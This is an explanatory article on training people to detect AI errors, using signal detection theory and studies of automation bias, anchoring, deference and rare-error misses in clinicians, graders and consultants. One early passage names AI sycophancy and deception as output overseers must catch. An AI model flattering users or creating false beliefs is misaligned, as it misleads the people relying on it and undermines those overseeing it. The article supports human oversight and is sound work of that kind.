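# Training people to catch AI errors, as distinct from training them to use AI productively

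## What an AI overseer does and how the skill is measured

Training people to catch AI errors means teaching them to notice when a model's output is wrong, flattering or misleading, and to act on it. Most AI courses aim instead to help people get more or better work out of a model. The two kinds of training are easy to confuse because the same person often needs both skills and uses them together.

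Between October 2023 and August 2024, a large health system in New York City gave its clinicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages. Clinicians could use the draft, edit it, or write their own reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used electronic record logs to trace what 75 of them did. Overall use of the drafts was low, at 19.4%, and refining the prompts raised it from 12% to 20%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports New York University research which found that clinicians replied about 20 seconds faster with a draft, though reviewing and editing might offset the gain.

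Those numbers help a hospital decide whether the software is worth paying for. They don't measure how many drafts contained a mistake, or whether the clinicians who used those drafts would have spotted it. A clinician may ignore most drafts because many contain bad medical advice, or just because of their tone.

### Two goals for training

Productivity training aims to help people get more or better work out of AI. A typical example is a course in prompting, which teaches people how to phrase a request and which jobs to hand over. Its natural measures are the ones from New York: how often people use the output and how much time they save.

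Oversight training is instruction or practice meant to make people better at detecting AI errors, including sycophancy and deception, which are hard for users to notice. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Deception is output that systematically creates false beliefs and serves some end other than the truth. For the New York clinicians, oversight training would cover where the drafts tend to go wrong and how to check a doubtful line against the patient's chart. Their skill would be measured by the bad drafts they stopped and the good drafts they let through.

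The same behaviour can score well on measures of oversight and badly on measures of productivity. A clinician who spends three minutes comparing a draft with the chart and finds nothing wrong has lost three minutes by the productivity measure, but this is ordinary work for an overseer, since nobody knows beforehand which drafts contain errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output among the organisational conditions that undermine oversight. The two goals do not always conflict, since a better prompt can leave fewer errors to catch, but usage rates and time saved do not measure whether anyone is catching the errors that remain.

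### Detecting a problem and doing something about it

An overseer is a person who monitors an AI system's output or actions and steps in when they are wrong. Some people do this all day, but many more do it for a minute at a time as part of another job. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI contributes to more than 200 stories a day and a person checks every one.

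The definition of good oversight used here comes from *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2025 seminar of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. *Challenges of Human Oversight* defines human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risk sufficiently, and suggests measuring whether overseers detect erroneous outputs and whether they override them. An earlier paper, *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), similarly defines effective oversight as reliable error detection plus effective intervention. A radiologist who sees that the software has missed a bleed on a brain scan but signs the report anyway has detected the error without intervening.

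The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), an EU authority, reads "effective" as meaning involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which rules out a person who is present but changes nothing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists what an overseer needs to have that impact: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. Training mainly affects the knowledge, since no course gives a junior doctor the authority to overrule the hospital's software. Overseers can also lose that knowledge through deskilling, which happens when a machine takes over the work that kept a skill in practice.

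Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish two kinds of error an overseer can make. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when a doctor sends a draft that gives the wrong dose. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when software that summarises a consultation leaves out an allergy and the doctor relying on the summary misses it too. Omission errors may well be harder to avoid. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that wrong content is at least on the page, whereas catching missing content requires the reader to recognise what is absent. Researchers often trace both kinds of error to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of one's own checking, or to complacency, which means checking an automated system less than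 the task requires.

An overseer's aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The familiar failure is over-reliance, or accepting output that is wrong. Rejecting everything would prevent all commission errors but make the AI useless. Gaube and colleagues call calibrated reliance "appropriate reliance" and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. They consider it harder than taking over when a system breaks down or spotting its errors, because the overseer must also avoid adding harm by overruling a system that was working well.

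Asking overseers whether they checked carefully is a weak test, because people don't reliably judge how well they oversee AI. In interviews with and observation of 12 everyday AI users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

### Graders who went on grading

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people with grading experience in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI grader. Each workshop had three participants. They received two exam exercises with 41 student answers each, a printed sample solution, and the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given every answer. The researchers explained that university rules required a human overseer to check whether the points were valid and to identify possible errors. Participants had 20 minutes, or less than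 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants started grading the answers themselves. People in all four groups compared their own marks with the model's, and all four groups later decided that they could not check every test this way. One psychologist, who knew that the job was oversight, attributed this to the layout of the answers, saying "I reverted to old habits of grading exams".

Forming an independent judgment first is a reasonable instinct. Designers of AI tools sometimes require it through cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can accept AI advice, such as writing down their own answer. But doing this for 82 answers uses up all the time the grading system was supposed to save. Trattner's article on the Norwegian newsroom includes the line "The check is cheap for whoever did the work", but these graders had not done the work, so they had to read each answer from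 scratch.

On reflection, the groups came up with plans that look more like overseeing. Several wanted to work out where the model was weak and read only those tests, starting with answers that had received full points or none, or that were unlike any other answer. One group would have looked for students who failed because the model gave them too few points. Others proposed checking the tests that were easiest or most fun to check, which would help little unless those tests happened to contain the model's mistakes. With only 20 minutes, an overseer's main task is choosing which tests to read, which an examiner who marks every test never has to do.

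Intervening was also awkward. One participant concentrated on tests with full points, since that seemed the most efficient place to find mistakes, but felt bad because every correction took points away from a student. Another worried less about overly generous points and looked for students who might fail because of the model's error, and felt better about the work. The grading scheme didn't specify which errors matter, so both participants were making that policy decision themselves.

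The workshops collected experiences and interface ideas, not scores, so they cannot show that the people who regraded caught fewer errors than they would have by sampling. The first 20 minutes of twelve people's work are also a weak basis for predicting what overseers do after a month. But most of these competent graders regraded even though they had been clearly instructed to oversee. That is decent evidence that overseeing is a separate task, and that being good at the underlying work does not automatically make someone good at overseeing it.

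### Signal detection theory

If overseeing AI is a separate skill, a training course needs a way to tell whether trainees have improved at it. Counting the errors they catch is a flawed measure, for a reason psychologists have understood for decades.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a flawed memory test. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and is asked whether they have seen each one before. A participant who answers yes every time scores 100%, whether they have an excellent memory or remember nothing. Mixing in 25 new faces exposes the difference, because someone who always says yes now gets half the answers wrong. Similarly, an overseer who rejects every AI output gets a perfect score for errors caught, even if they can't tell errors from correct work.

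Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates the two things the first test mixed up. An overseer's judgment has four possible results.

| | Output is wrong | Output is right |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer rejects it | Hit | False alarm |
| Overseer accepts it | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. These two rates cover the whole table, because the remaining wrong outputs are misses and the remaining right outputs are correct acceptances.

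The theory then supposes that every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but suspicion is noisy, so a fluent error can seem fine and a true but surprising claim can seem wrong. Right and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves on a scale of suspicion, with the curve for wrong outputs centered higher. The reviewer picks a point on the scale and rejects every output above it.

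Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It expresses how well a reviewer tells wrong output from right output, whatever their general level of suspicion. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off point, counted from the midpoint between the peaks, and expresses how much suspicion a reviewer needs before calling an output wrong. The formulas are

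d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can compute z. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell correct output from incorrect output. A c of 0 means the reviewer leans toward neither accepting nor rejecting, a positive c means a trusting reviewer who needs strong evidence to reject something, and a negative c means a suspicious one.

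The sign of c depends on what a study treats as the signal, so the same sign can mean opposite things in different papers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people taking advice from an AI, counts accepting the advice as the "yes" response, so in that paper a negative c means the person tends to trust the AI.

### Three reviewers

Take 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are wrong and 900 are right, and give the whole set to three reviewers.

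| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 100) | Good outputs rejected (of 900) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| B | 80 | 135 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| C | 80 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.90 | 0.61 |

For reviewer A, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.80. Adding them, halving the sum and flipping the sign gives a c of 1.15. The same steps give the values in the other rows.

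A and B have almost the same d′, although B catches twice as many errors. They differ in their criterion. B rejects outputs on much weaker grounds, and so catches 40 more errors but also rejects 117 more good outputs. A could have done nearly as well as B without getting any better at telling errors from good outputs. If A's sensitivity stayed at 1.80 and A became suspicious enough to catch 80 errors, A would wrongly reject about 152 good outputs, against B's 135. B's extra skill therefore saves only about 17 good outputs from rejection.

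C catches the same 80 errors as B while rejecting no more good outputs than A. This requires a better ability to tell errors from good outputs, and d′ rises by more than a full unit. C's criterion differs from A's, even though both wrongly reject 2% of the good outputs, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves. C's curves are further apart, so the midpoint is closer to the cut-off.

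Accuracy alone would obscure these differences. A makes the right call on 92.2% of outputs, B on 84.5% and C on 96.2%. When errors are this rare, accuracy mostly rewards accepting outputs. Someone who accepted all 1,000 unread would be right 90% of the time, more often than B.

B rejects about three more good outputs than A for each extra error caught, so an employer should prefer B if letting an error through does more than three times the harm of a needless rejection. That is surely true of drug doses, but probably not of newsletter subject lines. The best criterion also depends on the AI's accuracy. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, a neutral lean works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and people should accept more advice from a more accurate AI. A course that shifts people's criterion towards the right amount of suspicion for their job and system is therefore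 useful, but this is different from teaching them to see errors they could not see before, and it may stop being useful when the system changes.

### Skill and suspicion in real studies

In practice, the criterion (c) can shift without a change in sensitivity (d′). Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had different forms of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Compared with the unaided group, c was 0.19 lower for people given only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those also given an explanation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. When the AI helped people explore the evidence without recommending an answer, c was about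 the same as in the unaided group.

That experiment shows that the way a tool presents its output can change how readily people say yes while their discrimination stays much the same. It does not show that recommendations make people worse at catching a model's mistakes, because the signal was a theme in a puzzle, not an AI error. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ and had no effect on the criterion. That conclusion seems too strong, since the participants were lay people, some of whom knew more about such puzzles than others.

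Other measures can improve without either skill or suspicion changing much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking computer-use agents (AI programs that operate a computer on someone's behalf). It found that people located errors faster and felt more confident in their judgments, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The added speed is useful, but added confidence without added accuracy is, if anything, a drawback.

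To compute d′, a researcher has to know which outputs are wrong. Nobody knows this in live work, so d′ can't be computed from usage logs like those from New York. Researchers usually solve this with planted errors, which are known mistakes deliberately put into AI output to train or test reviewers. The test also needs good outputs, preferably including some that look suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out how to test people's work with AI, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring people on whether they leave those statements alone.

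Calculating d′ also requires plenty of both wrong and right outputs. If a test contains five planted errors and someone catches all five, the hit rate is 1, z of 1 is infinite, and d′ has no value. Wixted gives a standard repair, which counts the perfect score as 4.5 out of 5. But then catching four errors instead of five lowers d′ by 0.44, a large change for one item that the reviewer may have skimmed. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is often untrue of real data. An alternative is to show people two outputs, one right and one wrong, and ask which is wrong. Their answers don't depend on a criterion, so percent correct becomes a fair score. But overseers at work rarely get to compare a bad answer with a good one.

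Many published figures still cover only half of the table. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a large benefit to patients, but the figure doesn't show how often reviewers "corrected" something that was already right. The omission is worse in a training study, because the purpose is to measure how the reviewer changed. Participants could catch twice as many errors as before whether a course turned reviewer A into B or A into C. Unless the study also reported false alarms, readers could not tell whether the course had taught people to recognise mistakes or only to reject more.

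## Why people accept wrong answers from AI

Reviewers often let through errors they know enough to spot. Researchers have offered several explanations. People may stop paying attention to a system that usually works, or let an answer already on the screen sway their judgment. They may also defer to a source that seems more competent, or see so few errors that they stop expecting any. Although these causes overlap and most experiments mix at least two of them, they call for different training.

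### Attention drifts away from reliable systems

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives the standard account of the attention problem. Earlier work had mostly treated complacency as a problem for people who monitor machines, such as pilots using autopilot, and automation bias as a problem for people who take advice from computers. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because in both, people shift their attention away from information that would expose the machine's mistake.

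In their model, inattention to a machine reinforces itself. A person overseeing a machine usually has other work to do at the same time. How much attention they give the machine depends on how reliable it has been, their general attitude to automation, and how demanding the other work is. With a reliable machine, they look at the raw information less often, or look at it without taking it in. Because the machine is usually right, usually nothing bad happens, so they get no sign that they are checking too little and check even less. When the machine fails, they make a commission or omission error.

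A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh fits this account. Participants did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Those whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

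*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists reading breast X-rays with AI help. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists fixed their eyes on fewer of the relevant spots and for less time, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured omission and commission errors in the same experiment. 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree were asked to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Exactly one drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the dangerous drug for another three, and flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one for the remaining three.

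| Software's alerts | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students working alone missed about half of the dangerous drugs, and correct alerts helped them greatly. But with wrong alerts they did much worse than with none, refusing the safe drug 64% of the time and the dangerous one only 22% of the time.

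The omission figure is hard to interpret because every missing alert came with a false alert for another drug. Some students may have dealt with the flagged drug and assumed they had found the problem. Software that flagged nothing might have misled fewer of them.

Lyell and colleagues also varied the workload. Neither interruptions nor longer patient histories made a significant difference to automation bias. This is slight evidence against the idea that people neglect a machine because other tasks compete for their attention. However, the longer histories did not clearly make the task harder even without alerts, so the experiment was a weak test of that idea.

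The researchers told the students beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the alerts against the built-in drug reference. A short course on AI risks would teach roughly the same thing. Every student got this warning, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with. The warning may have prevented some errors, but plenty remained.

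Training aimed at attention would have to change what people do when nothing looks wrong. A doctor would need to habitually open the drug reference even for drugs that weren't flagged. Even that may not be enough. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments with planted errors are the best test of that claim.

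### An answer already on the screen

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgments close to a figure or answer they have already seen. It can affect them even when they are paying full attention.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten AI ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

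| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still got most of the images wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

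These drops probably overstate the damage that wrong suggestions do. They compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. The figures also can't isolate anchoring, because a radiologist who trusted the system or barely looked at the image would have given the same ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for the exact percentages, but a drop of 37 points among very experienced radiologists is much harder to dismiss as no effect.

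Anchoring shows up more clearly in the size of people's corrections. *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people supervised an algorithm that predicted performance in percentiles. They changed 60% of the predictions that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of those with smaller errors. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the smaller ones. Even in the right direction, a change of 9.6 percentiles would leave most of a large error in place. The supervisors couldn't see the true scores, so they may not have known which errors were large, but overseers in real jobs usually can't see the correct answer either.

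To counter anchoring, training would have to get people to commit to a view before they see the AI's. Sánchez describes a similar pattern of good reliance, in which clinicians form their own hypotheses first and treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence, though this is a proposal and hasn't been tested. Writing a full answer first is too slow for most jobs. A quicker habit would be to note a plausible range for a number, or a few points that a summary has to include, before opening the output. The list would also help people catch omissions, because they could compare the output against it. Starting to check only after seeing the AI's answer is a weaker remedy, partly because people tend to look for evidence that supports that answer.

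### Deference to a more competent source

People may also notice that an answer looks wrong but accept it because they think the source knows better. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same wrong answer and changing only the name attached to it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had given the score, and others that an AI system had. The score was too harsh for some exercises, which had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and too lenient for others, which had one right and deserved a 2. Each answer was marked correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair score by counting. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

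When the score was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points away from the fair grade if they thought the score came from a colleague, and 1.58 points away if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points to this gap, making it 22% larger than under the human label. The raw averages differ by only about 14%, so the 22% figure depends partly on the adjustment. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

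The score itself matters more than the label. If teachers had left the harsh score at 5, the gap would have been 3 points, and they closed only a little more than half of it even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. Some of the remaining gap may be ordinary variation in how teachers mark, since no group graded the exercise without a score attached. But it looks a lot like anchoring, with a smaller amount of deference to AI.

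Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer to a harsh AI because they read strictness as competence. In their statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect. This explanation is less certain than the main result. Teachers gave those ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. They also rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient condition, which is odd if they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

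The teachers were, on average, somewhat unwilling to let AI grade, scoring −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. As a group, they still left more of a harsh AI score in place. The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those confident with technology. *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's article about the experiment, presents this as one of the most striking findings, but the statistical evidence for differences between the groups is weaker than that suggests, because some of the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

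People do not always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence. If both were reacting to the same shadow on the same image, their agreement was weaker evidence than the radiologists assumed.

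In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, but also put less effort into checking when the AI was confident. They attribute the weak response mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment.

This makes general distrust a poor goal for training. It would push the radiologists further in the wrong direction and would not restore the fact-checkers' effort. The teachers already had a list showing which answers were correct, but they needed to act on it. Training to reduce deference would therefore have people practice overruling a confident system and giving a reason, and would show them how often the system is right on that kind of case. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, makes a similar point in the Monash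 article: "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." Her team is developing a course to show teachers how and when their judgment is likely to be wrong.

### Errors become too rare to expect

The causes so far depend on people's relationship with a machine. Rarity causes misses even when there is no machine to trust.

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that later experiments found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards,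 and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

Wolfe, Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell later studied expert readers of mammograms. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of their findings, the experts missed 30% of the cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when they saw the same images in a test where it was common. People may also behave differently in a test for other reasons.

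The effect also applies to particular kinds of target, with people more likely to miss the rare ones. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Someone overseeing an AI might similarly catch its familiar mistakes but miss a kind that it makes once in a thousand answers.

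When targets are rare, people become less willing to report them but don't seem to get worse at recognising them. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people's criterion, or how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare. People's sensitivity, or how well they could tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report bigger shifts, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

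Immediate feedback made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. If AI errors are rare, an overseer who promptly learns whether each output was right would similarly come to expect no errors.

Mind wandering, as well as a change in criterion, may lead people to miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and most analyses suggested that mind wandering explained more of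 the misses than rarity itself did. The researchers do not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, because some analyses also found a direct effect of rarity.

Mind wandering may also help explain why people miss more rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it means a ten-minute test of oversight may overstate how well people catch errors over a longer session. Reading AI-written reports is more varied than watching a pointer, so the decline may be slower, but a reviewer working through a long queue of mostly correct outputs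 has a similar job.

People miss some errors because they respond too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of the resulting misses if given the chance. This supports letting people undo a response at least as much as it supports training them. Slowing people down is a less promising remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced delays and working in pairs. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between longer periods of rare targets without feedback. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it lowered people's criterion without improving their d′.

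Training people to catch rare errors would therefore have to change what they expect to find, and it would have to be repeated regularly because they see so few errors in ordinary work. Training can do less about fatigue or wandering attention, where shorter shifts would probably help more. All of this evidence comes from people searching images or displays. It is a reasonable guess that it applies to written AI output, but people could miss a false sentence in a legal memo for different reasons than they miss a T among Ls in a visual search test.

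### Expertise and better models

Domain expertise helps with some of these causes more than others. Very experienced radiologists form firmer opinions of a mammogram and are better able to keep them when the AI's suggestion is wrong, which would explain their advantage in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But expertise doesn't make cancer any less rare, and it doesn't keep a radiologist attentive after two hundred normal images. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how much rarity shifted their criterion. It is sensible to hire experts as overseers, but they need oversight training too.

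Improving an AI reduces its errors but makes people less likely to catch those that remain. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024) describes an experiment in which a mock AI drew boxes around possible target letters in an image. As the boxes became more accurate, people became faster and more accurate overall, but they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped checking what was inside. People who realised that the AI was poor searched the images more thoroughly and found more of the targets it had missed.

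Part of this decline is rational, and signal detection theory can put a number on it. Suppose that missing an error does k times as much harm as rejecting a good output. The criterion that minimises total harm is then

c = ln(right outputs ÷ (k × wrong outputs)) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. As wrong outputs become rarer, the fraction grows and the best criterion rises. Take reviewer B from the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.88, and suppose that a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless rejection. The table shows what happens if B always uses the best criterion.

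| Outputs that are wrong | Best criterion (c) | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.06 | 84% | 16 |
| 1% | 1.22 | 39% | 6 |

The better model is still an improvement, since 6 errors get past B instead of 16. But B now catches fewer than half of the errors, despite being just as skilled and careful as before. The calculation also assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to recognise as the old ones. If the better model makes only subtle mistakes, B's d′ will fall as well.

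Large trials show that AI can be worth using despite its errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. A hospital with results like these has good reason to keep the software, but daily work will give its radiologists little practice at catching the cancers the software misses. If the hospital wants them to catch those cancers, training has to provide that practice.

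## What productivity training does to error detection

Most AI courses aim to make people faster and better at using AI, which may not help them notice when it is wrong and may even make them worse at noticing. This matters if daily work gives people too little practice at catching errors, because a course is the obvious place to get more.

### What AI courses teach

Prompting courses concentrate on writing requests, which is a different skill from judging the answers. Udemy's *ChatGPT Generative AI Prompt Engineering for Business* teaches learners to build a prompt from instructions, context, and the form the output should take. They practise in a simulation by writing a prompt for a city government project.

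CBT Nuggets' *Explore AI Prompt Engineering Fundamentals*, a course for workplace teams, teaches that the quality of the output is "directly proportional to the quality of the prompt". This is a reasonable way to get beginners to write better prompts, but it would mislead an overseer who believed it. A model can give a wrong answer to an excellent prompt, and someone who wrote the prompt carefully may take that care as evidence that the answer is right.

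Other courses do cover AI's failures. A session for executives at the Stockholm School of Economics in April 2026 includes a part on how unevenly AI performs (SSE Executive Education, 2026). Its example is a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. AI often recommends walking, although the car has to be there too. This memorable example should persuade anyone who thinks AI doesn't make silly mistakes. But the error is obvious as soon as people read the answer, unlike most of the errors that get past overseers.

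Outlines like these don't show how long a course spends on each topic, so they give only a rough idea of how much of it concerns checking. Two courses used in experiments are more informative, because both included material on AI's mistakes and were followed by a test with wrong AI output. One took half an hour and the other 20 hours.

### The BCG experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did realistic consulting tasks. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

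The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it. The consultants had good reason to try hard and got no reward for finishing early. BCG told supervisors which consultants ranked in the top 20%, and those in the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards their bonus.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, from the first concept to the marketing. GPT-4 was good at this task. Graders scored the work on a 10-point scale, and the average was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 after the overview. The gap between the two AI groups is small but statistically significant, so the overview succeeded as productivity training.

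The other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. The chief executive of a fictional company, Kleding, wanted to know which of its three brands, for men, women and children, to invest in. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand than the spreadsheet alone did. Consultants could find the right answer by reading the material carefully or by pushing GPT-4 to think the problem through.

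| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Persuasiveness of the memo (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 clearly hurt performance. The consultants who had it were capable of solving the case, since most of their colleagues did so without help. Following GPT-4's wrong answer was a commission error. If some consultants simply took that answer and the rest did as well as people working without AI, then about 16% of the group with GPT-4 alone would have made this error, as would 29% of the group that also had the overview.

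Skill protected consultants only partially. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer et al., 2023), BCG's own article about the experiment, reports that GPT-4 lowered performance on the case by 17% even among the consultants who had done best on a similar task without AI.

The evidence that the overview made things worse is weaker. The two AI groups differ by 10.6 percentage points. If the overview had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large 8 to 10% of the time (p = 0.08 to 0.10, depending on what the analysis controls for). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the group sizes, runs from about 1 point in the overview's favour to about 22 points against it. Candelon and colleagues write that the trained consultants did "considerably worse", which is true of the averages but makes the result sound more certain than it is.

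Even at the favourable end of the same interval, the overview helped by only about a point, so it is very unlikely to have protected consultants much from GPT-4's mistake.
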